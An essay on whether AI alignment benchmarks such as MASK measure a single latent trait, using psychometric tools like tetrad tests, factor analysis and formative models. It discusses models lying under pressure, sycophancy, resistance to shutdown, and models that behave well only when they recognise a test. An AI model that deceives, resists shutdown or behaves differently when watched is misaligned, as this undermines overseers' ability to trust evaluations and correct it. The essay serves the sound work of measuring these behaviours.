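# Testing whether alignment benchmarks measure a latent trait: tetrad tests, causal search and interventions

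## Two ways a test score can relate to a trait

An alignment benchmark is a set of prompts or scenarios that tests how an AI model tends to behave, rather than what it can do. Evaluators score the model's response to each prompt, average the scores, and report the result under the name of a trait such as honesty. Interpreting the average as a measure of that trait means assuming that the model has a single property that shows in all of its responses. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological attributes, has a long literature on when this assumption is reasonable. Its methods for checking the assumption include comparing the correlations between test items, searching for groups of items with a common cause, and intervening on the supposed cause to see what changes.

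*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an honesty test of 1,500 cases in which a language model has some incentive to state a falsehood. The cases fall into six types: well-known facts, facts supplied privately in the prompt, doubling down on an earlier falsehood, fabricating statistics, continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods, and writing disinformation on request. In most cases, the evaluators put the model under pressure and separately ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They treat a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief, and count a statement under pressure that contradicts it as a lie. The honesty score is the percentage of cases without a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and so scores 73.4, while Grok 2 lied in 63.0% and scores 37.0.

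A model's honesty score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13.1% of cases, the lowest rate in the full table of results, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9%, which is also the lowest. In the remaining cases it evaded the question or had no steady belief to contradict. It therefore ranks as the most honest model in the table if the score is based on how rarely a model lies, and as the least honest if it is based on how often a model is explicitly honest. Both rules are in use. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines its honesty score as the proportion of honest responses, and gives about 45% for the coding model it covers against 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

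The mix of cases also affects the score. Suppose model A lies in 10% of the well-known-fact cases and 60% of the disinformation cases, while model B lies in 35% of each. With equal numbers of the two types, both models score 65. With three well-known-fact cases for every disinformation case, A scores 77.5 and looks clearly better than B, which still scores 65. With the proportions reversed, A scores 52.5 and looks clearly worse. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), which argues against scoring AI systems with human tests, gives a real example from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average favours models that are good at law, and nobody has shown that law is the better indicator of general intelligence.

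An *item* is one scored prompt or scenario. An *indicator* is any observed score used in a test of structure, whether it comes from a single item, a group of items such as MASK's fabricated statistics, or a whole benchmark. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model assumes in order to explain or summarise the observed scores. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. An analyst can fit a latent variable to almost any table of scores, so fitting one does not establish that the tested models have a corresponding disposition.

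Statistical methods for studying a test's structure use differences between models. Each model scores some distance above or below the average on each of two indicators. Multiplying the two distances for each model and averaging the products over all the models gives the covariance, which is positive when models that lie little in one type of scenario also tend to lie little in the other. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The average score on each indicator doesn't show whether the scores vary together. For example, Ren and colleagues report that, averaged over models, no one type of scenario accounts for a disproportionate share of the lies, but this doesn't show whether the same models lie in each type.

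### The two models

In a reflective model the latent variable causes the indicators. Each indicator has its own equation:

x_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here x_i is the score on indicator i, η is the latent variable, and the error term ε_i is everything else that affects that score, such as chance, an odd wording, or a habit the tested model has only in that kind of scenario. The loading λ_i is the number of points x_i rises when η rises by one unit. In a diagram, the measurement model is a circle labelled "honesty" with arrows to six boxes, one for each type of scenario. Each box also has an arrow from its own error term, and no arrow joins one box to another.

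If the error terms in this equation are unrelated to one another and to η, the covariance of two indicators equals λ_i λ_j times the variance of η. When η and the indicators are scaled to a variance of one, two indicators with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.40. All of that correlation comes from η, so it would vanish among models with the same value of η.

A formative model has the arrows the other way round, so that the indicators make up the latent variable:

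η = γ_1 x_1 + γ_2 x_2 + … + γ_k x_k + ζ

Each γ_i is the weight of one indicator, and ζ, the disturbance, stands for whatever else goes into η and is missing from the list of indicators. In the diagram six arrows run from the boxes up to the circle, and ζ has an arrow into the circle too. The boxes may correlate with one another to any degree or not at all, since the equation puts no restriction on them. Fix the weights by decision and leave out ζ, and what remains is a *composite*, a weighted sum with no claim that anything lies behind it. (Methodologists disagree about whether formative measurement is measurement at all.)

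An evaluator may well compute the same plain average under either model, but the justification differs. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015) explain in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* that adding up reflective indicators makes sense because each estimates the same thing and the errors tend to cancel. Formative indicators have no common quantity around which errors could cancel, and a high value on one indicator can be hidden by low values on the rest, so the evaluator has to justify the weights separately.

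### Thermometers and newborns

Thermometers in a bath are reflective indicators. When the water warms, all their readings rise. Warming one thermometer by hand doesn't change the water temperature or the other readings, and removing one makes the measurement less precise but doesn't change the temperature. A reading test is supposed to work the same way. A child who reads better should do better on every passage, and the examiner can replace a passage about whales with an equally hard one about trains.

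The Apgar score, by contrast, is a summary of how much about a newborn needs attention, so it can be useful even if the signs it adds up don't correlate across babies. Virginia Apgar devised it in 1952. One minute after birth, and again at five minutes, a clinician gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs: skin colour, pulse, reflex response, muscle tone and breathing. A baby who is blue all over and a little limp but otherwise well gets seven points. So does a baby with a slow pulse, weak breathing and poor muscle tone whose colour and reflexes are good.

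In real delivery rooms, the signs are partly related. According to *The Apgar score and race*, Apgar regarded colour as a delayed picture of breathing and heart rate, since a baby turns blue only after some time without enough oxygen. A blue baby with a good pulse and good breathing is therefore recovering. Colour is also the sign that fits worst with the others. In data on 2,093 newborns, *Assessing the postnatal condition* reports that heart rate, tone, reflexes and breathing each correlated with the extent of resuscitation at five minutes (0.44 to 0.52), but colour did not. That would be a reason to drop colour from a reflective scale, but in a formative score the sign that does not vary with the rest may add the most. *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room* attributes the equal weights to Apgar's wish for a score that staff could determine easily, so they do not imply that the signs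 are equally important.

The first practical difference is that reflective indicators of one latent variable have to correlate, while formative indicators may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. In a standard example of formative indicators, job loss, divorce and a death in the family all add to life stress, but there is no reason to expect them to occur together.

The models also differ on whether indicators can be dropped or swapped. Petersen, in the textbook chapter *Constructs*, compares this to the difference between a sample and a census. A reflective scale needs only a sample of the possible indicators, because equally reliable ones are interchangeable, whereas a formative index has to include every part of the thing, and leaving one out changes what the index is about. As a rule of thumb, *Indexing vs. Measuring* suggests that a test is probably an index if it is hard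 to imagine what new indicators would make up a parallel form of it. The rule gives a mixed result for MASK. More cases of fabricated statistics are easy to write, but it is less obvious what would replace "disinformation on request", or whether a benchmark without it would still be about the same kind of honesty.

The models also differ in whether indicators should change together. If η rises in a reflective model, every indicator with a positive loading should rise with it, and a change confined to one indicator is a change in that indicator's error term. By contrast, a family's socio-economic status can rise because one parent gets a raise, even if nobody's education changes. In MASK, if training a language model to stop fabricating statistics makes it more honest in the reflective sense, it should also double down less. If it improves only on statistics, the training has changed a specific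 habit rather than the model's honesty.

### What the usual statistics calculate

Evaluators who want to show that their items belong together usually turn to one of three calculations.

Factor analysis starts from the table of correlations between indicators. The analyst looks for a set of loadings whose products reproduce those correlations as closely as possible, and assigns the rest of each indicator's variance to that indicator alone. If one set of loadings reproduces the correlations well enough, one factor is enough; if not, the analyst adds a second factor, and so on. The procedure assumes the reflective equation and finds the best loadings assuming a factor exists.

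Principal components analysis looks similar but makes no such assumption. Each component is a composite of the indicators, with weights set by an algorithm. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest possible variance (the squared weights must add up to one), the second is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Every table of correlations has a first component, even when nothing connects the indicators. *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics*, another textbook chapter, lists treating a component as evidence of a reflective latent variable among the field's common mistakes.

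Cronbach's alpha is a single figure for how well a set of items hangs together. Its ingredients, as *Statistics notes* in the British Medical Journal lists them, are the number of items k, the variance of each item s_i², and the variance of the total score s_T²:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ s_i² / s_T²)

When the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. Positive covariances make the total vary more and push alpha towards one. Adding items also raises alpha, which is a problem for AI benchmarks. Ten items with equal variances and an average correlation of 0.02 have an alpha of 0.17. With 1,500 such items, the number in MASK, alpha is 0.97. Alpha can also be high when the items measure more than one trait. A hundred items in two blocks of fifty, correlating at 0.3 within each block and at zero between the blocks, have an alpha of about 0.95.

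Citing alpha as proof that a score is reflective is also somewhat circular. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a guide to judging research on health questionnaires, records an expert panel's agreement that alpha and related statistics can be interpreted only for items that already form a reflective model and measure one construct. Streiner, in *Being Inconsistent About Consistency*, likewise distinguishes questionnaires whose items are effects of an underlying trait from those that need not be internally consistent.

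None of these calculations can show which way the causal arrows run, because they all start from correlations or covariances, which are the same in both directions. Poor sleep causes fatigue and fatigue spoils concentration, so the three correlate without a common cause. Among language models, a developer who trains against one kind of lie has probably trained against the others too, and six separately trained habits would then correlate across models. Petersen concludes that data alone cannot determine whether a construct is reflective or formative. High correlations fit either model, but correlations near zero count heavily against a single reflective trait. A one-factor model also implies more exact relations among the covariances, which the tetrad test checks.

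### Dispositions and untested situations

It may seem odd to credit a language model with dispositions, but the word commits nobody to an inner life. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, start from a wine glass. The glass on the shelf is fragile although nothing is happening to it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. They treat what an AI system can do and what it tends to do in the same way, as claims about what would happen under stated conditions, and write the disposition as

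p(v | π, θ)

the probability of a behaviour v given the relevant properties π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. To measure fragility one keeps the glass the same and varies the force. To measure honesty under pressure one would keep the model the same and vary the pressure: how urgent the user's need appears, how well the user justifies the request, whether there are signs of oversight. A capability is a disposition that varies with the difficulty of the task, and a propensity is one that varies with the incentives. The disposition is the whole curve, and an average over one collection of prompts is at most a few points on it. (Their worked example of honesty, strangely, scores whether a model gives out disallowed advice. The name of a trait and the behaviour that stands in for it can drift apart even in a paper on measurement.)

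A claim about a disposition also has to specify whether the disposition belongs to the model or to the whole product. A glass in a padded box is still fragile. Similarly, a content filter may make the product less likely to lie while leaving the model as likely to lie as before.

Voudouris and colleagues are sceptical of latent variables extracted from benchmark data alone, because such estimates depend on which other systems are in the sample, whereas a glass's fragility doesn't depend on which other glasses it is compared with. They illustrate a related point with a cup of tea. Somebody who knows nothing about heat dips in a few tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, gets a positive reaction from five of the eight indicators, and announces that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Heat does cause all the reactions, so the reflective diagram is correct, but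 62.5% is not a temperature. Showing that indicators share a common cause is therefore not enough to show that their score measures it. The common cause is still worth testing for, because if MASK's six types of scenario had none, no calibration could make their average a measure of one disposition.

The linear equation can also fail when a single disposition does exist. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. Suppose a model is offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, but a very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. Success on such an item therefore rises and then falls as risk aversion increases. Two items that peak at different levels of risk aversion could correlate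 weakly or even negatively across models, although one propensity drives both, so it is safer to score which way a model leans than whether it chose well. Using a statistical model that allows for this rise and fall, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, though these were mild propensities, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue.

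A safety claim needs that kind of prediction, but in much less favourable conditions. Evaluators cannot give a model a real opportunity to help build a biological weapon and watch what it does, so they have to reason from situations they can test. On the reflective reading, they can do this because the scores on six types of scenario give an estimate of η, which would also influence the score on a seventh. On the formative reading, the seventh score is a separate term in the sum, and evaluators cannot predict it from the first six without a further reason to think it would be similar.

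A composite can predict outcomes. Apgar noted that the newborn score predicted survival for groups of babies, though not for the individual infant, and doctors can check this because they learn which babies survived. No such records exist for the situations that worry safety researchers most, so the argument that a score predicts behavior in them has to rely on the latent variable.

It then matters what the latent variable is. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on Aristotle's notion of character and language models, lists several possible causes of the same compliant answer, including a stable representation of the value in question, a reward-seeking shortcut, a strategically deceptive policy, and a habit that depends on cues of being evaluated. Suppose that models differ mainly in how well they recognise a test. Those that recognise it would behave well in all six types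 of scenario, so the scores would correlate and a single factor would fit them well. That factor would not predict what the models do when they take the situation to be real.

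## Writing down the competing models before testing

A factor that stands for honesty and a factor that stands for skill at recognising tests can fit the same scores equally well. To choose between explanations, an analyst first has to draw a diagram of each one, with an arrow for every causal influence it assumes, and work out what the diagram implies for the covariances. A tetrad test checks these implications for four indicators by taking the product of one pair of covariances, subtracting the product of another pair, and comparing the result with zero wherever the diagram implies zero. A clear difference from zero counts against the diagram, but a result near zero is equally consistent with every other diagram that has the same implication.

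Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, analyze five survey questions about health that 483 Americans answered in 1991. Two questions asked how people rated their health and how satisfied they were with it. The other three asked about an illness bad enough for a doctor's visit in the past year, a hospital stay or disability in the past year, and a hospital stay or disability in the four years before that. A diagram with all five answers as effects of perceived health failed the tetrad test (p < 0.001). A diagram in which the three events cause perceived health and the two ratings reflect it passed (p = 0.44). Other diagrams might pass just as well, so choosing among those that pass depends on knowledge of the subject. The successful diagram was tested only because someone had thought about whether illness changes perceived health or the other way round.

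As a running example, suppose an evaluator has five benchmark scores for each of many AI models and wants to report them together as "alignment". The benchmarks cover refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception under pressure, and resistance to shutdown. The evaluator reverses the scores on the last four so that a high score is always good.

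### The conceptual checks

One way to check the direction of cause is to ask whether a change in alignment should change all five scores, and whether a change in one behaviour should change alignment. The answer depends on what the evaluator means by alignment. If it means behaving well in these five respects, a developer who trains away resistance to shutdown has made the AI model more aligned by definition, and the indicators are formative. If it means a general concern to do what users and developers would endorse, more of that concern should improve all five scores, but removing one bad habit need not increase it. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, cite a similar case. The violent television, games and music a child consumes add up to exposure to media violence, but the same three measures could be effects of a taste for violent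 entertainment.

Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, list four conditions that either relation must meet to be causal: cause and effect are distinct things, they vary together, the cause comes first, and no rival explanation accounts for the link. If alignment just is the five behaviours, the first condition fails, because a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. The third is hard to meet for any arrow that starts at a score, because an AI model's weights exist before the test. A recorded refusal rate of 92% cannot change the disposition that produced it. A trained habit of refusing could still cause a broader disposition, and the score would then be evidence of the habit.

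Whether indicators are interchangeable also helps to tell the models apart, because dropping a formative indicator changes what the score measures. Over-refusal is the hardest of the five alignment scores to drop, because it identifies an AI model that gets full marks for refusing harmful requests by refusing everything. Sycophancy and deception are closer to interchangeable, at least when the sycophancy consists of agreeing with a false claim. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns against inferring interchangeability from a high correlation, since shared wording or a shared method can also produce one.

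Training that makes an AI model quicker to refuse will probably raise its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so after the reversal those two scores should correlate negatively. A single trait that raises all five scores cannot produce a negative correlation. A low correlation is weaker evidence against a single trait. Edwards points out in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* that it may only mean the reflective measures are poorly designed. Shutdown scenarios that no AI model treats as real would be an example.

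Reflective indicators should also have the same outside causes and consequences. A developer can reduce over-refusal by adding harmless borderline requests to the training data, but there is no obvious reason why that would affect behaviour at shutdown. Sycophancy plausibly grows when training rewards answers that users like. The consequences also differ, since over-refusal annoys customers and resistance to shutdown threatens the operator's control. A single trait behind all five indicators looks unlikely on these checks, though one behind sycophancy and deception is still plausible.

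### Five candidate models

The simplest candidate has one common cause, alignment, with an arrow to each of the five scores. If AI models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, it would have to give over-refusal a loading of the wrong sign, implying that better-aligned AI models refuse more harmless requests. An evaluator could fit that, but would struggle to justify calling the factor "alignment".

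The scores may instead have several correlated causes. Caution drives the two refusal scores, honesty drives sycophancy and deception, and a curved line between caution and honesty allows them to correlate. If the loadings are 0.7 and the two latent variables correlate at 0.3, sycophancy and deception correlate at 0.49, but either one correlates with refusal of harmful requests at only about 0.15. Resistance to shutdown belongs to neither pair, so it would be the only indicator of its own latent variable. An analyst cannot separate a latent variable from the error in its only indicator except by assumption, so the evaluator would need to add another shutdown test or split the existing one into groups of items.

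In a MIMIC model, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes", some indicators (x) cause the latent variable and others (y) reflect it:

η = γ_1 x_1 + γ_2 x_2 + γ_3 x_3 + ζ

y_1 = λ_1 η + ε_1

y_2 = λ_2 η + ε_2

The successful health diagram has this form. For alignment, suppose developers mostly train models directly on refusal, over-refusal and sycophancy, and the resulting habits generalise into a broader willingness to cooperate with human oversight. That willingness then affects how models behave in deception and shutdown scenarios, where they have had less direct training. The three trained behaviours are the x's, and the behaviours in the deception and shutdown scenarios are the y's.

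As Kruasom notes, not every x has to be an indicator. The equation for η could also include the AI model's size, but size is not part of alignment. Bollen and Bauldry call such a variable a covariate. It enters the equation exactly as a causal indicator does, so we can distinguish the two only by how η is defined.

A pure composite is a weighted sum of the five scores with no error term. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models as "measurement by fiat" and gives the example of professional accreditation, where some authority decides which criteria count. A company's checklist for releasing an AI model works the same way. No pattern of correlations could refute the composite, so it doesn't compete with the other candidates as an explanation, but the evaluator can still report it if they all fail.

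Finally, the behaviours may influence one another directly, with no latent variable. An AI model that learns to refuse harmful requests also starts refusing harmless ones that look similar. One that tends to agree with users more easily states falsehoods under pressure, and one that readily deceives can hide its attempts to avoid shutdown. Kruasom notes that such direct links can produce much the same covariances as a common factor, so a good fit for the one-cause model would not rule them out.

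The candidate models predict different results if a developer reduces sycophancy as an isolated habit. With one common cause, or several, the other four scores do not change. In the MIMIC model, the scores for deception and resistance to shutdown both improve. With direct influences, the deception score improves, and then the score for resistance to shutdown does too. The composite score rises by sycophancy's weight times the improvement, which implies nothing about the other behaviours.

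### Causal-formative indicators and composites

Writers on measurement have used "formative" both for the x's in a MIMIC model and for the ingredients of a composite, which has caused much confusion. Bollen and Bauldry separate the two. A causal-formative indicator belongs to the concept and affects it. If x_1 rises by one unit and the other causes stay fixed, η rises by γ_1. The disturbance ζ covers unmeasured causes. Since γ_1 is an effect, it should stay the same whichever consequences of η the analyst looks at, apart from chance and changes of scale.

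The variables in a composite have weights rather than effects, and they need not represent a single concept. In one example, Bollen and Bauldry combine age, sex and race into a demographic composite only to compare their joint influence on an outcome with that of education. The best weights would be different for another outcome, which is acceptable for a composite.

Suppose the evaluator treats all five scores as causal-formative indicators of alignment and has no other data. No method can then estimate the γs, because η is unobserved and any set of weights fits as well as any other. One outcome helps, say the rate y_1 at which human reviewers approve of an AI model's conduct in real use. If η takes its scale from y_1, then y_1 = η + ε_1, and substitution gives

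y_1 = γ_1 x_1 + … + γ_5 x_5 + (ζ + ε_1)

An ordinary regression can estimate these γs, but it gives only the sum of the two error variances. The evaluator therefore cannot tell how much of the unexplained variance comes from aspects of alignment that the five scores miss and how much is noise in the reviews.

A second outcome, y_2 = λ_2 η + ε_2, makes it possible to estimate the variance of ζ if its errors are unrelated to those of y_1. The regression coefficients for y_2 are λ_2 times those for y_1, so their ratio gives λ_2. The remaining covariance between the two outcomes after both regressions is λ_2 times the variance of ζ. In the health data, the two ratings served as the outcomes, and the estimated variance of ζ was clearly above zero, which ruled out a composite.

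### The dispute over formative measurement

The main objection to formative measurement also stems from its need for outside outcomes. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, worry about interpretational confounding, in which the data give a latent variable a different meaning from the one the researcher intended. The estimated weights are those that best predict the chosen outcomes, so different outcomes can produce a different variable under the same name. Howell and colleagues advise researchers to use reflective measures whenever they can.

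Franke and colleagues show the effect in data on 331 films. They formed a variable called personnel attractiveness from the power of a film's stars, director and producer. When the outcomes were the number of cinema screens in the first two weeks, stars had the largest weight (0.20, against 0.12 for directors). When the outcomes were professional reviews and viewer ratings, only the director's weight was distinguishable from zero (0.11). Both versions fitted the data. The weights in an "alignment" variable could easily shift in the same way. Over-refusal will probably dominate if the outcomes are customer complaints, but it may hardly count if they are incidents in which an AI agent evades its operator.

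Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the weights shift because the diagram is wrong. If five behaviours cause one variable and that variable causes the outcomes, the weights should not depend on which outcomes the analyst picks, so weights that shift by more than chance are evidence against the diagram. Bollen and Bauldry later suggested that the two sides had been describing different things, since shifting weights are normal for composites but a warning sign for causal-formative indicators.

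This reply makes the objection testable, and Franke and colleagues derive the exact form of the test. Behaviour i affects outcome j only through η, so its effect is γ_i β_j, where β_j is the effect of η on that outcome. The ratio of a behaviour's effects on outcomes 1 and 2 is therefore β_1/β_2 for every behaviour. If alignment affects complaints twice as strongly as it affects incidents, each of the five behaviours must too. Over-refusal probably causes many complaints and almost no incidents, and resistance to shutdown probably does the reverse, so a single formative alignment variable would probably fail the test. It could pass trivially if the evaluator chose two near-identical outcomes, such as two customer surveys, because almost anything has proportional effects on two versions of the same measure.

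Edwards wants to abandon formative measurement altogether. In one argument, he compares a formative construct to a survey item that asks for a single rating of three different things. An alignment score of 65 has this problem, since it could come from an honest AI model that resists shutdown or a compliant one that lies. He also objects that the formative equation treats the indicators as free of error. A deception rate of 20% from 100 independent prompts has a standard error of four percentage points, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

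His remedy is to give each behaviour its own latent variable with several reflective measures, and to draw arrows from those latent variables to alignment. Alignment would then need direct measures too. If nobody can think of any, he would drop alignment from the model and relate the five behaviours to the outcomes separately. The first option still has causes running into a latent variable, but it no longer treats the scores themselves as causes.

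Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, reject seven common criticisms of these indicators, including confounding, measurement error and failed proportionality. They argue that critics often confuse causal-formative indicators with composites, or blame formative indicators for problems that all indicators have. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* counts them among the few exceptions to a general rejection of formative measurement. The disagreement makes little practical difference for the five alignment scores, because if the weights change with the outcome, neither side would accept the result as a measure of one thing called alignment.

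### Propensities with two bad ends

All the equations so far are linear, but some propensities are harmful in both directions. Too little caution makes an AI model help with an attack, and too much makes it useless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model this by giving each item an ideal band, from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u. An AI model with propensity θ succeeds with probability

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

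where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. The first σ is close to 1 when θ is well above the lower limit, and the second when θ is well below the upper one. The constant A scales the peak to 1, and a sets the steepness, which they adjust so that success is about 50% at either limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the usual curve for a capability, where more is always better.

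The width of the band depends on the item. In one of their examples, an AI model that likes red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, even a slight liking for red leads to a mistake when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong liking does when the blue pot holds $200.

A plainly harmful request sets only a lower limit on how cautious an AI model should be, while "How do I kill a Python process?" sets only an upper limit. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix sets both, since a model with too little caution might supply a recipe and one with too much might refuse to give the warning.

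A linear one-factor model can roughly handle items with one limit by giving them positive or negative loadings. It fails for items with two limits. Suppose three AI models have caution levels of −2, 0 and 2. On each of two sets of harmful requests they score 10, 50 and 90, and on each of two sets of chemical questions they score 10, 90 and 10. Caution determines all four scores, but the covariance between either harmful set and either chemical set is zero. The two sets of the same kind correlate perfectly. A factor analysis would therefore report two unrelated factors. A tetrad test would reject a single common cause, because the product of the two within-kind covariances is large and the product of two cross-kind covariances is zero.

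It is less clear how much the two-sided model improves prediction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push twelve AI models towards seven levels of each of four propensities, and the estimated propensities mostly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.9 or more. They then predicted success on six ordinary benchmarks, with and without information about propensities. Adding this information raised accuracy by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and produced no detectable gain on benchmarks it had seen.

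An evaluator can avoid the problem by writing items with one limit each. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 28 propensities. Each of its 8,376 items is meant to separate two adjacent levels on a seven-level scale, so success should only rise or only fall along the scale. Getting the limits right is harder. When a second language model rated the items without seeing the intended limits, it matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The battery includes need for power and Machiavellianism but not sycophancy or resistance to shutdown, so the evaluator in the running example would need to write new items for those two.

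## Collecting scores from many AI models

A tetrad test compares covariances computed from a table with one column per indicator and one row per observation. In the running example, the columns are the five alignment scores. The rows could be released AI models, training checkpoints, fine-tuned copies of one model, or repeated runs of one model under different prompts. The choice of rows changes what a correlation between sycophancy and deception means.

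### What a row stands for

If the rows are released models, a positive correlation means models that flatter users less also tend to lie less under pressure. The reason could be anything that differs between models, such as size, release date or the developer's spending on safety training. Released models are the natural choice for comparing products.

Checkpoints are copies of an AI model that its developer saves during training. A positive correlation between two behaviours across checkpoints means that they change together as training goes on. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because any two behaviours that improve steadily will correlate, as a child's height and vocabulary do. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next, instead of the scores themselves, reduces this problem.

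An evaluator can also take one AI model and train, say, sixty copies of it on different data. A positive correlation then means that training that reduces flattery also tends to reduce lying, which is closer to a causal claim. But the correlation depends partly on the data the evaluator chose. If every training set that discourages flattery also contains examples of admitting mistakes, the flattery and lying scores will be correlated whether or not one disposition affects both. The evaluator can avoid this by independently randomizing which kinds of examples go into each training set.

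When testing one model repeatedly, the evaluator varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. A positive correlation between flattery and lying then means that prompts that make the model flatter more also make it lie more. Rerunning the same prompts won't work, because separate conversations with the same model under the same instructions are independent draws. The scores would correlate at about zero across runs, however strong the model's dispositions are.

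Structure across released models need not hold inside any one of them, so the rows should match the claim the evaluator wants to make.

### Families of models

Released models are not independent draws either. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyse 4,287 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models. Many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, a problem they call pseudo-replication. Safety data have the same problem. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 chat models, including 36 from Alibaba's Qwen series and 19 from Mistral. Two entries in the catalogue they used were probably the same model under two names. Their results differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, while repeat runs of each entry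 differed on about 10%.

The design effect, a formula from survey sampling, gives a rough idea of the cost. For families of m members whose scores have a within-family correlation of ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of observations divided by the design effect is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. In an example with invented family sizes, 134 AI models come in families of about five, with a within-family correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 134 models carry as much information as about 45 independent ones. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.30, the usual 95% interval for 134 independent models runs from 0.14 to 0.45. For 45 independent models, it runs from 0.01 to 0.55, which barely excludes zero.

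The formula strictly applies to an average score. A covariance is an average of products, so the relevant ρ is the within-family correlation of those products. If both scores have a within-family correlation of 0.5 but are unrelated to each other, the products correlate at only 0.25. The design effect is then 2, and the 134 models are equivalent to 67 independent models.

Model families can also create a correlation between scores. Suppose one developer's models average 90 on both sycophancy and deception, and another's average 60 on both. Within each developer's models, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5. With equal numbers of models from each developer, the scores correlate at 0.9 overall. Sampling more models from the same two developers would narrow the confidence interval but not change the correlation.

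An evaluator can keep one AI model per family, or keep them all and calculate standard errors by resampling whole families. The evaluator can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer at a time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that statistics for individual questions stayed fairly stable under this check, which used 122 AI models and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Subtracting each family's average shows whether a correlation also exists within families. That may be too strict, because if a developer instils real honesty in all its models, the subtraction removes the resulting difference between families.

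### Items, scenario families and whole benchmarks

The columns can be single items, scenario families (groups of items with the same set-up) or whole benchmarks. Averaging over items reduces noise. If any two items correlate at 0.1, the averages of two separate groups of 20 correlate at 0.69. But averaging amplifies the effect of anything the items share, whether or not it is the trait of interest. For example, a slight tendency for longer answers to score better could be barely visible in any pair of items but dominate the correlations between averages.

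An average score can also hide what the items have in common. Task 15 of bAbI, an older reasoning test, is supposed to measure deduction. An AI model might read that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must work out what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes a factor analysis of about 1,000 of these items, which fell into three clusters that matched their correct answers. One cluster contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", another contained nearly all those with the answer "wolf", and the third contained nearly all those with the answer "mouse" or "cat". The models evidently differed in which animal they tended to name, and not just in how well they reasoned.

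A tetrad test needs four indicators, and scenario families chosen by content in advance are safer indicators than random quarters of a benchmark. Suppose half the items measure honesty and half measure an unrelated trait. Each random quarter then contains about the same mixture, so the covariances between quarters are all about equal and the tetrads vanish even though there are two traits. MASK's six types of scenario give 15 different sets of four, and each type has enough cases to average out much of the noise.

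### Scores with two or three values

Most alignment items are scored pass or fail, and the ordinary correlation between two such items depends on their difficulty as well as on how closely they are related. Suppose 90% of AI models pass one item, 50% pass another, and every model that passes the harder item also passes the easier one. The correlation is only 0.33, even though the items are as closely related as their pass rates allow.

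This can make a tetrad test reject a single trait even when one exists. For example, suppose one trait determines the results on four items. The same 90% of models pass the two easy items, and the same 50% pass the two hard ones. The items within each pair correlate at 1, but each easy item correlates with each hard item at only 0.33. The tetrad computed from these correlations is 1 × 1 − 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.89 instead of zero. A factor analysis would find one factor for the easy items and another for the hard ones.

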